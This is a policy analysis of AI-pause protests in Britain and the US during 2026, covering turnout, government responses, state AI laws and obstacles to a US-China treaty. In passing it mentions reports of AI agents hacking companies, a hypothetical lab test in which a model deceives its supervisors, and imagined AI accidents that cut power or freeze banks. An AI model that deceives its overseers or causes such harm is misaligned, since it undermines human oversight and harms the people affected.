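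Campaigners concerned about AI's effects on jobs and children have sometimes got results without protesting against a government. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI, among other things. Their targets were employers, whom Ortiz and colleagues found to be somewhat easier targets than national governments. Parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides testified to the US Senate in September 2025, and the next month two senators introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

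Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, treats this variety as a strength. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that he told the February marchers, "We do not agree on everything," but said they had all concluded that AI should slow down. The signalling account partly supports him, because a government learns more from an unexpected alliance than from a crowd of committed activists. But a government can also satisfy one part of the alliance and ignore the rest.

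### How many people came

| Date | Protest | Turnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest, London | 2 |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others, London | More than 300 |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable's walkout, at OpenAI's office | About two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK, London | About 1,000 |
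| 5 December 2026 | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, London | Hundreds |

The February figure comes from the organisers. PauseAI (2026) called the march the largest ever specifically about AI. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer who took part put attendance in the "thousands", but the organisers' lower figure is far more credible because they have no reason to undercount their own march.

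The walkout of 20 October took place at many sites but seems to have drawn few people to each. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports rallies in 50 US cities and college campuses, with about two dozen people at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If every site had drawn that many, the national total would have been about 1,200, though some campuses may well have drawn more. The organisers of the "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump planned over 3,000 rallies for 28 March 2026, and more than 9 million people were expected, DW reported. That would average about 3,000 people per rally.

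On 21 November about 1,000 people, most of them young, marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to demand a treaty, CiudadCCS reports. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the same figure. Two weeks later Pull the Plug led another march from the BBC, with giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills puts that crowd in the hundreds, as does Royle (2026) in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*. The organisers of the two marches had marched together in February. By marching separately, they showed the prime minister two modest crowds instead of one larger one, although even the combined crowd would probably have been below 2,000.

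PauseAI UK's protests are small, but its supporters expect them to grow quickly. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post on the LessWrong forum, says that the protests double in size every seven months, and imagines a march of a million people that forces the prime minister to open talks on a global pause. A commenter on the post doubted that this would happen in time. At that rate, growing from 300 people in February 2026 to a million would take 11.7 doublings, or almost seven years. The crowd would be about 10,600 by February 2029, when the commenter expects AI to outdo top human experts at almost everything.

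Turnout in London grew faster than that, doubling about every five months between February and November. But much of the growth followed Coxon's warning, so it looks more like one jump than a steady trend. The scenario's last step is also doubtful, since a London march of about that size did not change Tony Blair's policy on Iraq.

### Small, or manufactured?

Conservative bloggers mocked the September protests. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Eastman (2026) put "protests" in quotation marks when describing events in San Francisco, at OpenAI's office in Bellevue and in Poland. Welborn (2026) used the same headline and called the protest small.

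Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people outside a major technology conference, nine days after Coxon's warning had put AI at the top of the news. That is a poor turnout for the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

The word "manufactured" is less convincing. Matching T-shirts show that somebody planned and paid for a protest, but an organised protest can still have genuine public support. Professional campaigners spent seventeen months preparing the defeat of SOPA, and millions of people then signed petitions.

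A more serious version of the charge is that AI companies benefit from the alarm, because people assume that a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Miller told Foot it was "totally understandable" that people suspected a "bizarre marketing stunt", but said that many leading scientists agree about the risk. Coxon's case supports Miller, because a researcher who resigns and accuses the company of recklessness is unlikely to be promoting it. The suspicion is more plausible for executives who warn of disaster while continuing to build AI.

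### Local disputes over data centres

Plans for data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI, have drawn much bigger crowds relative to the local population. XLinks, an energy company, wants to build one with a battery storage site near Great Torrington in north Devon. A campaigner told the newspaper *Socialist Worker* that hundreds of people had joined public meetings and that the whole town opposed the plan (Royle). The town has about 6,000 residents, so even 200 people would be more than 3% of its population, though some probably came from nearby villages. The 1,000 marchers of 21 November equalled about 0.01% of London's population.

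People in Great Torrington know what they could lose if XLinks builds a data centre there. Cheryl, a farmer and local councillor, worries that it will need billions of litres of water in a dry year, although XLinks says its cooling system will not drain local supplies. Campaigners against data centres also know who can reject a project. In August 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a data centre after residents packed public meetings. The developer then looked for a way to build outside the city limits.

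Local opposition does not always succeed. A campaigner who spoke at the December march said that the housing minister, Angela Rayner, had pushed through a development with a data centre at the old Truman Brewery in east London, despite objections from residents and the council. Keeping a data centre out of one town also does little to slow AI if the company builds it elsewhere. But thirty-five people from north Devon travelled to London for the march, so local disputes can bring new people into the national campaign.

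### Agreeing with a demand and acting on it

Polls suggest that limits on advanced AI are popular. In a 2023 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60% of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74% thought it crucial to stop AI from exceeding human abilities. A 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. Both organisations campaign for such limits, and sponsors can choose questions that suit them. But the research centre AP-NORC, which does not campaign on AI, found in October 2026 that most American adults think AI is developing too fast.

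Very few of these people have done anything about it. Britain has about 55 million adults, so 60% is 33 million. The "tens of thousands" who joined PauseAI UK's campaign in September are at most 0.3% of that, and the 1,000 marchers in November are 0.003%. The comparison is rough, since the poll was three years older than the march and few people will travel across the country for an afternoon. It still shows that a favourable poll answer is weak evidence of willingness to act.

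Low turnout at protests may reassure a government. Ministers already know from polls that most voters want limits on AI, but a march of a few hundred people suggests that few would change their vote or spend a day protesting over the issue. Elections are a better test of how much voters care, because voting takes about the same effort whether or not someone cares about AI.

### Did PauseAI bring about the first AI summit?

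PauseAI's main aim in 2023 was to persuade one government to hold an international summit on AI safety. The British government announced one on 7 June, which PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* says was "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". That would put the protest at the start of May. Other accounts date the protest, a small gathering outside Microsoft's office in Brussels, to later that month, so the gap may have been shorter.

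Whichever date is right, much else happened in those weeks. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most respected researchers, left Google in early May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Six days later the same three executives signed the statement on extinction. AI was in the news so often that almost any campaign action that spring would have come shortly before some government announcement.

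The protest is also unlikely to have led to the summit on either account of how protest works. Only a handful of people took part, and they disrupted nothing and revealed nothing about wider opinion. Sunak would very probably have held the summit without them. PauseAI may still have helped to spread the idea of a summit among people who advised ministers, but the timing is not evidence that it did.

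Later protests had clearer goals but did not achieve them. PauseAI demonstrated on 13 May 2024 to get ministers to attend the next summit, in Seoul, and start talks on a treaty. The summit produced voluntary commitments from 16 companies and a statement by 27 countries. The French government hosted the third summit in February 2025, renamed it the "AI Action Summit" and made safety only one of its themes.

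### The British response in 2026

Government statements followed the September warnings within a week.

| Government action | What came shortly before | Gap | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain announces a summit, 7 June 2023 | AI executives' statement on extinction, 30 May | 8 days | No |
| Speech by Britain's first secretary of state, 15 September 2026 | Coxon's warning, 8 September | 7 days | No |
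| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Coxon's warning, 8 September | 21 days | No |
| British prime minister proposes a "Manchester Compact", 30 November 2026 | PauseAI UK's march, 21 November | 9 days | No |

On 15 September, the day PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street, first secretary of state Louise Haigh told a trade union conference that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of those "at the forefront" of developing AI, meaning researchers like Coxon rather than the protesters.

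Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further on 30 November, telling a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" and could outpace human oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). He proposed that countries agree on four safeguards, the Manchester Compact, before the G20 summit in Manchester in 2027. The march nine days earlier may have helped to keep his attention on AI. But Haigh had already said that Britain was ready to work with other countries, and the host of a summit needs something to propose, so Burnham might well have proposed the compact without the march.

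Britain still had no law specifically on AI in mid-October, according to a House of Commons Library briefing cited by CiudadCCS. The government has talked about binding controls on the companies with the most powerful models. It also has a lot to lose by slowing those companies, since AI-related work accounted for 130,400 British jobs in 2025, 51% more than the year before, and £33.6 billion in revenue.

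### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted voluntary standards that include independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution" (Political Wire, *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal*, 2026). He also called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (*Media Monitor*, 2026, a digest of *Newsweek*'s coverage). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

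The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but no law penalises a company that breaks it.

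The freeze walkout cannot explain the accord, because it took place three weeks later. The protests before the accord were tiny. Coxon's warning, reports of AI agents hacking companies, and the midterm elections, then five weeks away, better explain its timing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 12 September that companies "must slow the pace" of improving their models. This partly met the London marchers' February demand that executives publicly support a pause, but it came more than six months after their march and four days after Coxon's warning.

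The accord's terms reflect the companies' influence. It imposes no pause, and on the day he signed it Trump also backed expanding data centres rapidly despite local concerns. Three days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down the kind of cooperation a treaty would need. The campaign therefore came no closer to any of its main demands, although outside audits are a modest step forward if the companies carry them out.

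### A proposed ban and the state laws

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Coxon's warning and almost seven weeks before the walkout. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Critics say it covers too much. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use.

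The bill came more from its sponsors' convictions and campaigners' existing proposal than from protest. Sanders had called in 2025 for a halt to new data centres, and the Future of Life Institute had published its call for a prohibition eleven months before the bill. The bill is not a concession, because its sponsors belonged to the minority in Congress and could not pass it. Unless Congress passes it by early January, they will have to introduce it again. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

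Several states, by contrast, have passed binding laws, and no large protest preceded any of them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict safety bill on 29 September 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Exactly a year later he signed a milder one, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

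The best explanation for these laws is patient work by a few state legislators, with help from safety groups that lobbied for them. Companies also lobbied and won a concession in New York, where the governor negotiated the maximum fine for a first violation down from the legislature's $10 million to $1 million before signing. PauseAI's American branch has also turned to lobbying. It planned a four-day conference in Washington for April 2026, *PauseCon US*, to train volunteers and take them to meet congressional staff.

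### Company money and the midterms

AI companies and their investors can try to influence policy without organising protests. Leading the Future, a campaign fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Anthropic, another AI company, funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. This helps safety campaigners, but it also gives critics a reason to ask whether the campaigners are promoting the rules Anthropic wants.

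So far, the AI industry's political spending has not reliably produced the results it wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, although large technology companies had wanted such a ban. In the November 2026 midterms, the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The industry's campaign groups did poorly in those elections and pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

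That result owed little to AI. Transformer's analysis found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates also mostly raised issues other than PauseAI's. They talked about job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). *Newsweek* had reported in September that the backlash over data centres was forcing candidates to address unfamiliar issues.

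The elections have probably improved the prospects for federal AI law more than all the marches of 2026 did. Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and summon company executives from January 2027. But Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and he has so far backed a voluntary agreement and faster construction.

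## Whether mobilisation could bring a rapid international agreement on AI

Mass protest could plausibly help bring about a national pause on advanced AI within weeks, especially after an accident. A binding agreement between the United States and China is much harder to reach, because it requires several decisions and American protesters can directly influence only some of them. Governments have sometimes agreed on treaties within months of a disaster, but the quickest treaties mostly did not restrict the dangerous activity itself.

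### The steps and who must agree

| Step | Who must agree | A fast precedent | Has protest achieved it within weeks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National halt | The president, if a law gives him the power | Germany's pause, 3 days after Fukushima | Yes, with the help of an accident |
| Licensing law | Congress and the president | Germany's phase-out law, 108 days after the pause | No clear example |
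| Matching halt by a rival | The rival's leader | The joint test halt of 1958, about 7 months after the Soviet one | No clear example |
| Signed text | Every government taking part | The 1963 test ban, after 10 days of talks | No. Protest had lasted over 5 years |
| Verification | Governments, with help from companies | None. The 1963 treaty avoided inspections | No clear example |
| Entry into force | Usually legislatures | A convention after Chernobyl, 31 days after signing opened | No clear example |

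A US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can avoid the Senate vote by signing an executive agreement, but a later president can usually withdraw from it alone.

Xi Jinping could accept a limit on training AI models with the support of a few colleagues, much as he ended zero-COVID, but public pressure is unlikely to make him do so. The Chinese authorities punish protesters, and unlike a limit on AI training, the rules people protested against in 2022 disrupted their daily lives.

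The Chinese government's public position leaves some room for talks. On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day Guo said countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI getting out of control. Guo also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). A UN agreement would probably take longer than a deal between two countries, since many more governments would have to accept the text.

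A government can order AI companies to stop without their consent, but it relies on them for information about what they are training. Some company leaders may welcome a common rule. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both said they agreed with the call for a slowdown, though they risked little by saying so.

The American and Chinese governments have reached two small agreements on AI. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and planned further talks for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The same month, Trump rejected global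 regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). These agreements show that the two governments can negotiate about AI, but neither agreement limits how powerful a model can be.

### Could the United States go first?

PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that a treaty could come later, because China was "pretty far behind" and a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough at first. That assessment of China is now out of date. The best Chinese models that anyone can download are only months behind the best American ones, so an American halt would gain only months unless China joined it. A halt in California alone would gain even less, since companies could train models in other states.

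PauseAI's argument about hardware is stronger. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs the leading ones for AI. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply of new chips. It would be harder for them to control the chips already in data centres, and Chinese companies also design their own chips.

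Protest in only one country can weaken that country's bargaining position. Chinese leaders have less reason to offer anything in return for an American halt if they expect protesters to force one anyway. A halt that expires unless China joins would give them more reason to act. They might still refuse, as the Reagan administration did when Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985.

### Why verification is so hard

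*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, argues that China and the United States both have reasons to refuse an enforceable agreement. It says China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its companies' training methods and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), while the United States can regulate its own companies and sees no reason to tie itself to a treaty.

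Inspecting a model's weights is particularly sensitive, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Inspectors could instead count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. This would protect the weights but reveal less about what the chips were doing.

Software improvements make the problem worse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about three- to sixfold each year.

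In an invented example, a treaty bans models above a level of ability that currently takes 10²⁷ calculations to reach. A hidden data centre has 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, or 10¹⁹ in total. It would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to train a banned model. Two years later, the same data centre could do it in 129 days if software improved threefold a year, or in 32 days if it improved sixfold. As software improved, inspectors would have to find smaller sites each year.

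### Have people ever held back a useful technology?

Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, argued in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that trying to stop AI is futile because general-purpose technologies such as printing and electricity always spread in the end. The Ottoman Empire did not allow printing in Turkish until 1727, and Japan's rulers shut out most foreign technology for more than two centuries, but both eventually gave way. Suleyman treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception because they are so hard to build. He thinks AI will spread because countries compete over it, researchers publish their work and companies expect huge profits.

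Charlie Harrison replies that Suleyman's own examples include delays lasting centuries, and that even a short pause might help make AI safe. He also thinks electricity and printing are poor comparisons, because individual inventors developed them. A few very large companies build the most advanced AI, so governments can find and regulate them more easily. Harrison therefore looked at technologies that many people feared and that had powerful commercial or military backers.

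He spent two to five hours on each of six technologies and estimated how much protests had raised the chance of each outcome. The table omits his estimate for Reagan's change of tone.

| Outcome | Who decided | Effect of protest, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger British climate policy, 2019 | One government | 40 to 70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | A university | 30 to 60 |
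| Europe's halt on genetically modified crops | Several governments | 30 to 50 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British experiment | The researchers | 10 to 30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | One government | 10 to 30 |
| National bans on ozone-destroying CFCs, late 1970s | Individual governments | 5 to 25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | One government | 5 to 15 |
| American-Soviet arms treaties after the Freeze | Two rival governments | 5 to 15 |
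| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | One government | 1 to 15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs, from 1990 | Many governments | 1 to 10 |

His estimates are lowest where many governments had to agree or where nuclear weapons were involved. An AI treaty would need rival governments to agree on a technology they consider vital to their security, so protest would probably have less effect on the treaty than on a national policy.

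These figures are rough judgements. Harrison chose technologies that someone had managed to restrain, which could make protest look more effective than it usually is. He also disclosed that he has taken part in AI protests. He first defined the effect of protest as 100% minus the chance of the outcome without protest. He corrected the definition after a reader pointed out that an event is not certain beforehand just because it later happens. If protest raises the chance from 40% to 60%, the effect is 20 points, but the original formula gives 60.

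### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

Harrison studied genetically modified crops much more thoroughly, spending 70 to 80 hours on them and surveying six historians. Campaigners had questioned the crops since the 1980s without much public response. The first imports reached Europe in March 1996, the same month the British government linked "mad cow disease" to human deaths. The cloning of Dolly the sheep became news in February 1997. Both stories made people more suspicious of food science, though neither was about modified crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

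Several countries banned genetically modified crops that the EU had approved, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products. In June 1999, five governments refused to approve any more of these crops, which stopped new approvals across the EU for several years. Harrison found no marches of tens of thousands of people. Small protests, consumer pressure and Green parties in government were enough to stop approvals, but this took more than three years from the first imports.

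The protesters had a major advantage that AI campaigners lack. Companies needed official approval to sell a modified crop in Europe, so governments could stop new crops by withholding it. No American law requires companies to get approval before training an AI model. Congress would have to create a licensing system before the government could block training in the same way, which is one reason to treat licensing and a treaty as separate goals.

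A campaign can also succeed while being wrong about the danger, so its success is not evidence that restraining the technology was right. Protesters restrained genetically modified crops, although most scientists consider the modified foods on the market as safe as ordinary ones.

### Does AI have stronger defenders?

Critics of Harrison's comparison said that AI companies could spend far more on lobbying than the opponents of earlier campaigns. He replied that American biotechnology companies had spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, probably more than the AI industry was spending when he wrote. That reply is much weaker now. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels alone in 2025, although that figure covers much more than AI.

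Harrison accepts the other half of the objection, that AI matters more strategically than the technologies he studied. Modified seeds were not a route to military superiority for any country. Sweden and Kazakhstan did give up nuclear weapons programmes, but both were small powers facing a much stronger neighbour, so they are weak evidence that the United States or China would give up a lead in AI.

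His study of genetically modified crops concluded that the AI campaign's biggest weakness was its lack of political allies. The campaign has since gained some, including the sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligence, but none with the power to impose a halt.

### The treaties after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two binding conventions.

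The first requires a country to notify others promptly if an accident could spread harmful radiation across a border. It entered into force on 27 October. The second sets out how countries can request and provide help, but lets each country decide whether to help.

The two quick conventions covered what governments should do after an accident, which was much easier to agree on than how to run their reactors. They set no safety standards, closed no reactors and imposed no penalty for failing to report an accident. They also left out compensation for countries that suffered from the fallout, and made it optional to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A binding convention on the safety of power plants did not follow until 1994, and the last reactor at Chernobyl kept running until December 2000.

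The negotiators could also build on a lot of earlier work. Both Cold War blocs already belonged to the IAEA, which had nuclear experts and lawyers on its staff. It had published voluntary guidelines on emergency help and on reporting accidents in 1984 and 1985. Without these, the conventions would surely have taken longer.

### When disasters lead to agreements

People who work on AI risk often hope for a "warning shot", an event that reveals a much greater danger without causing a global catastrophe. Past warnings have had very different results.

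| Event | Serious harm across borders | Cause | International result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | No | Clear | No treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Increasingly clear | Montreal Protocol, after about two years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Clear | Two conventions, after five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Little | Clear | A non-binding action plan |
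| COVID-19, from 2020 | Yes | Disputed | A treaty in 2025, without the United States |

A comparison of such cases suggests that an agreement is more likely when the harm crosses borders, its cause is clear, a trusted institution already exists, a solution is available, and the main governments have compatible interests. All five conditions held for the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. Even the chemical company DuPont came to support the protocol, because it expected to sell the substitutes.

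These conditions are a useful checklist but not a tested theory, because they come from a handful of famous cases. Fukushima, for example, may have produced no treaty partly because the conventions adopted after Chernobyl had already filled the most urgent gaps.

Wilkinson and colleagues reach similar conclusions from other crises. In 2008, banks failed in many rich countries at once, and existing institutions helped those countries agree on stricter banking rules. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. It led to reforms in Britain but very little international regulation, because no global institution had the authority to act.

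### What would count as a warning from AI?

An AI system that shut down electricity grids in several countries would meet the first condition. So would one that froze banks in both the United States and China. The bank freeze might do more to bring the two governments together, because both would have suffered. A laboratory test in which a model deceived its supervisors would probably do much less. It might alarm specialists, but it would not hurt anyone outside the laboratory.

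People could still disagree about what had happened. After a blackout, safety campaigners might conclude that humans had lost control of AI, while the AI company might blame a customer for setting the system up badly. Military officials might suspect a foreign attack and ask for more AI to defend against the next one. Investigators could trace radioactive fallout to a reactor, but they might need months to establish why an AI system acted as it did.

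Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that responses to AI will depend on how people interpret events as well as on what happens. In a bank run, the standard example, a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička also imagines people whose jobs and businesses depend on AI forming a bloc to defend it. If such a bloc grows, even a serious accident several years from now may produce less support for a halt than it would today.

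An AI accident might even increase the competition, because it could reveal a capability that governments want, which Chernobyl did not. A model that broke into thousands of foreign computers would frighten governments, but it would also show them how powerful a weapon such a model could be.

### Writing the treaty before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements. Officials would settle the purpose, main duties and wording in advance, then add or remove sections to fit the crisis. Crossing an agreed "red line", such as using AI to design biological weapons, would trigger certain steps automatically. Existing institutions would carry out as much of the agreement as possible. The researchers also propose that public AI safety institutes have formal powers in an emergency and that companies prepare ways to shut models down.

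Its main example is a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol that limits hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. A US-led draft was ready years before enough governments supported it. This shows that a prepared text can save time, but amending a successful treaty is far easier than negotiating a new one between rivals.

The proposal is sensible, but the disagreements that prevent a treaty now would also make it hard to write a detailed draft. The two governments could more easily draft the parts on reporting accidents and sharing information, building on the channel they announced in September. They would probably leave the parts on inspections and training limits blank. Campaigners and independent experts could write those parts without waiting for either government, as activists did with the bill that ended American nuclear testing in 1992. Their draft would not be binding,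 but it would give protesters something specific to demand after an accident.

### Illustration 1: an American moratorium

Suppose AI software managing electricity grids malfunctions and cuts power to parts of the United States and Canada for five days. Large crowds gather outside data centres and the White House. On the eighth day, the president orders a 90-day halt to the largest training runs. This speed is believable because one person can make the decision, the demand is to stop something, and the accident has made it urgent.

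The legal basis would be weaker, because no American law clearly allows a president to stop companies from training AI models. In April 1952, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during a labour dispute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. If a company sued over an AI halt, a court could suspend the halt sooner.

Passing a law to replace the order would probably be the slowest step. If Congress took 108 days, as Germany did in 2011, the halt would expire 18 days before the law passed. Congress could easily take longer, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Protest would have to continue for months after the president seemed to have given in.

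The halt might also do less than the protesters hoped. It would not affect the software that caused the blackout unless it covered the use of models as well as training. Companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods during the halt. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and better methods together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. At that rate, the first training run after a six-month halt could use about 3.2 times as much effective computing power as one just before it (√10 ≈ 3.2), so progress might jump when the halt ended.

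### Illustration 2: a limit agreed by the United States and China

In one hypothetical scenario, an AI system disrupts banks in the United States and China, and Trump and Xi meet three weeks later and promise to limit the most powerful models. If a draft already existed, their negotiators might finish a short text within a few months. Making it an executive agreement would avoid a Senate vote.

Agreeing on verification would very likely take longest. Negotiators would have to decide which chips to count, which buildings to inspect and what inspectors may see, and military data centres would be especially difficult. This could take years, and protesters could do little to help resolve the technical disputes.

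Leaders who wanted a quick agreement could leave out inspections, as they did in the 1963 test ban, but AI training is much harder to detect from a distance than a nuclear test in the atmosphere. Satellite images can reveal large data centres, but not whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. The two governments would therefore find it easier to agree on reporting accidents, or on human control of weapons, than on a limit to training.

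The two governments could also each declare a temporary halt and use their own intelligence agencies to monitor the other. The halt could begin within weeks and might give negotiators time to work on inspections. But one suspicious report could end it, and both militaries would have reason to prepare for that.

### The cost of hurrying

Wilkinson and colleagues warn that if a crisis comes before governments have prepared, the rules that follow may be badly designed. Countries left out of the talks may also have to live with rules they did not help write, as many poorer countries did after 2008.

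A fixed limit on computation is easy to write quickly but would soon become outdated. If software became three times as efficient each year, regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep banning the same level of ability, and after four years it would be 1/81 of its original level. A rule that first affected a few giant companies could eventually cover universities and small businesses, which would give it many more opponents.

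Rules made by one leader are also easy to undo. President Joe Biden signed an order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later, without needing a vote in Congress.

These risks are a better argument against a rushed treaty than against a short halt. A badly designed 90-day halt would delay some useful research and cost companies money, but it would end automatically. A treaty with the wrong limit could be very hard to amend, because any government that gained from the mistake could refuse to correct it.
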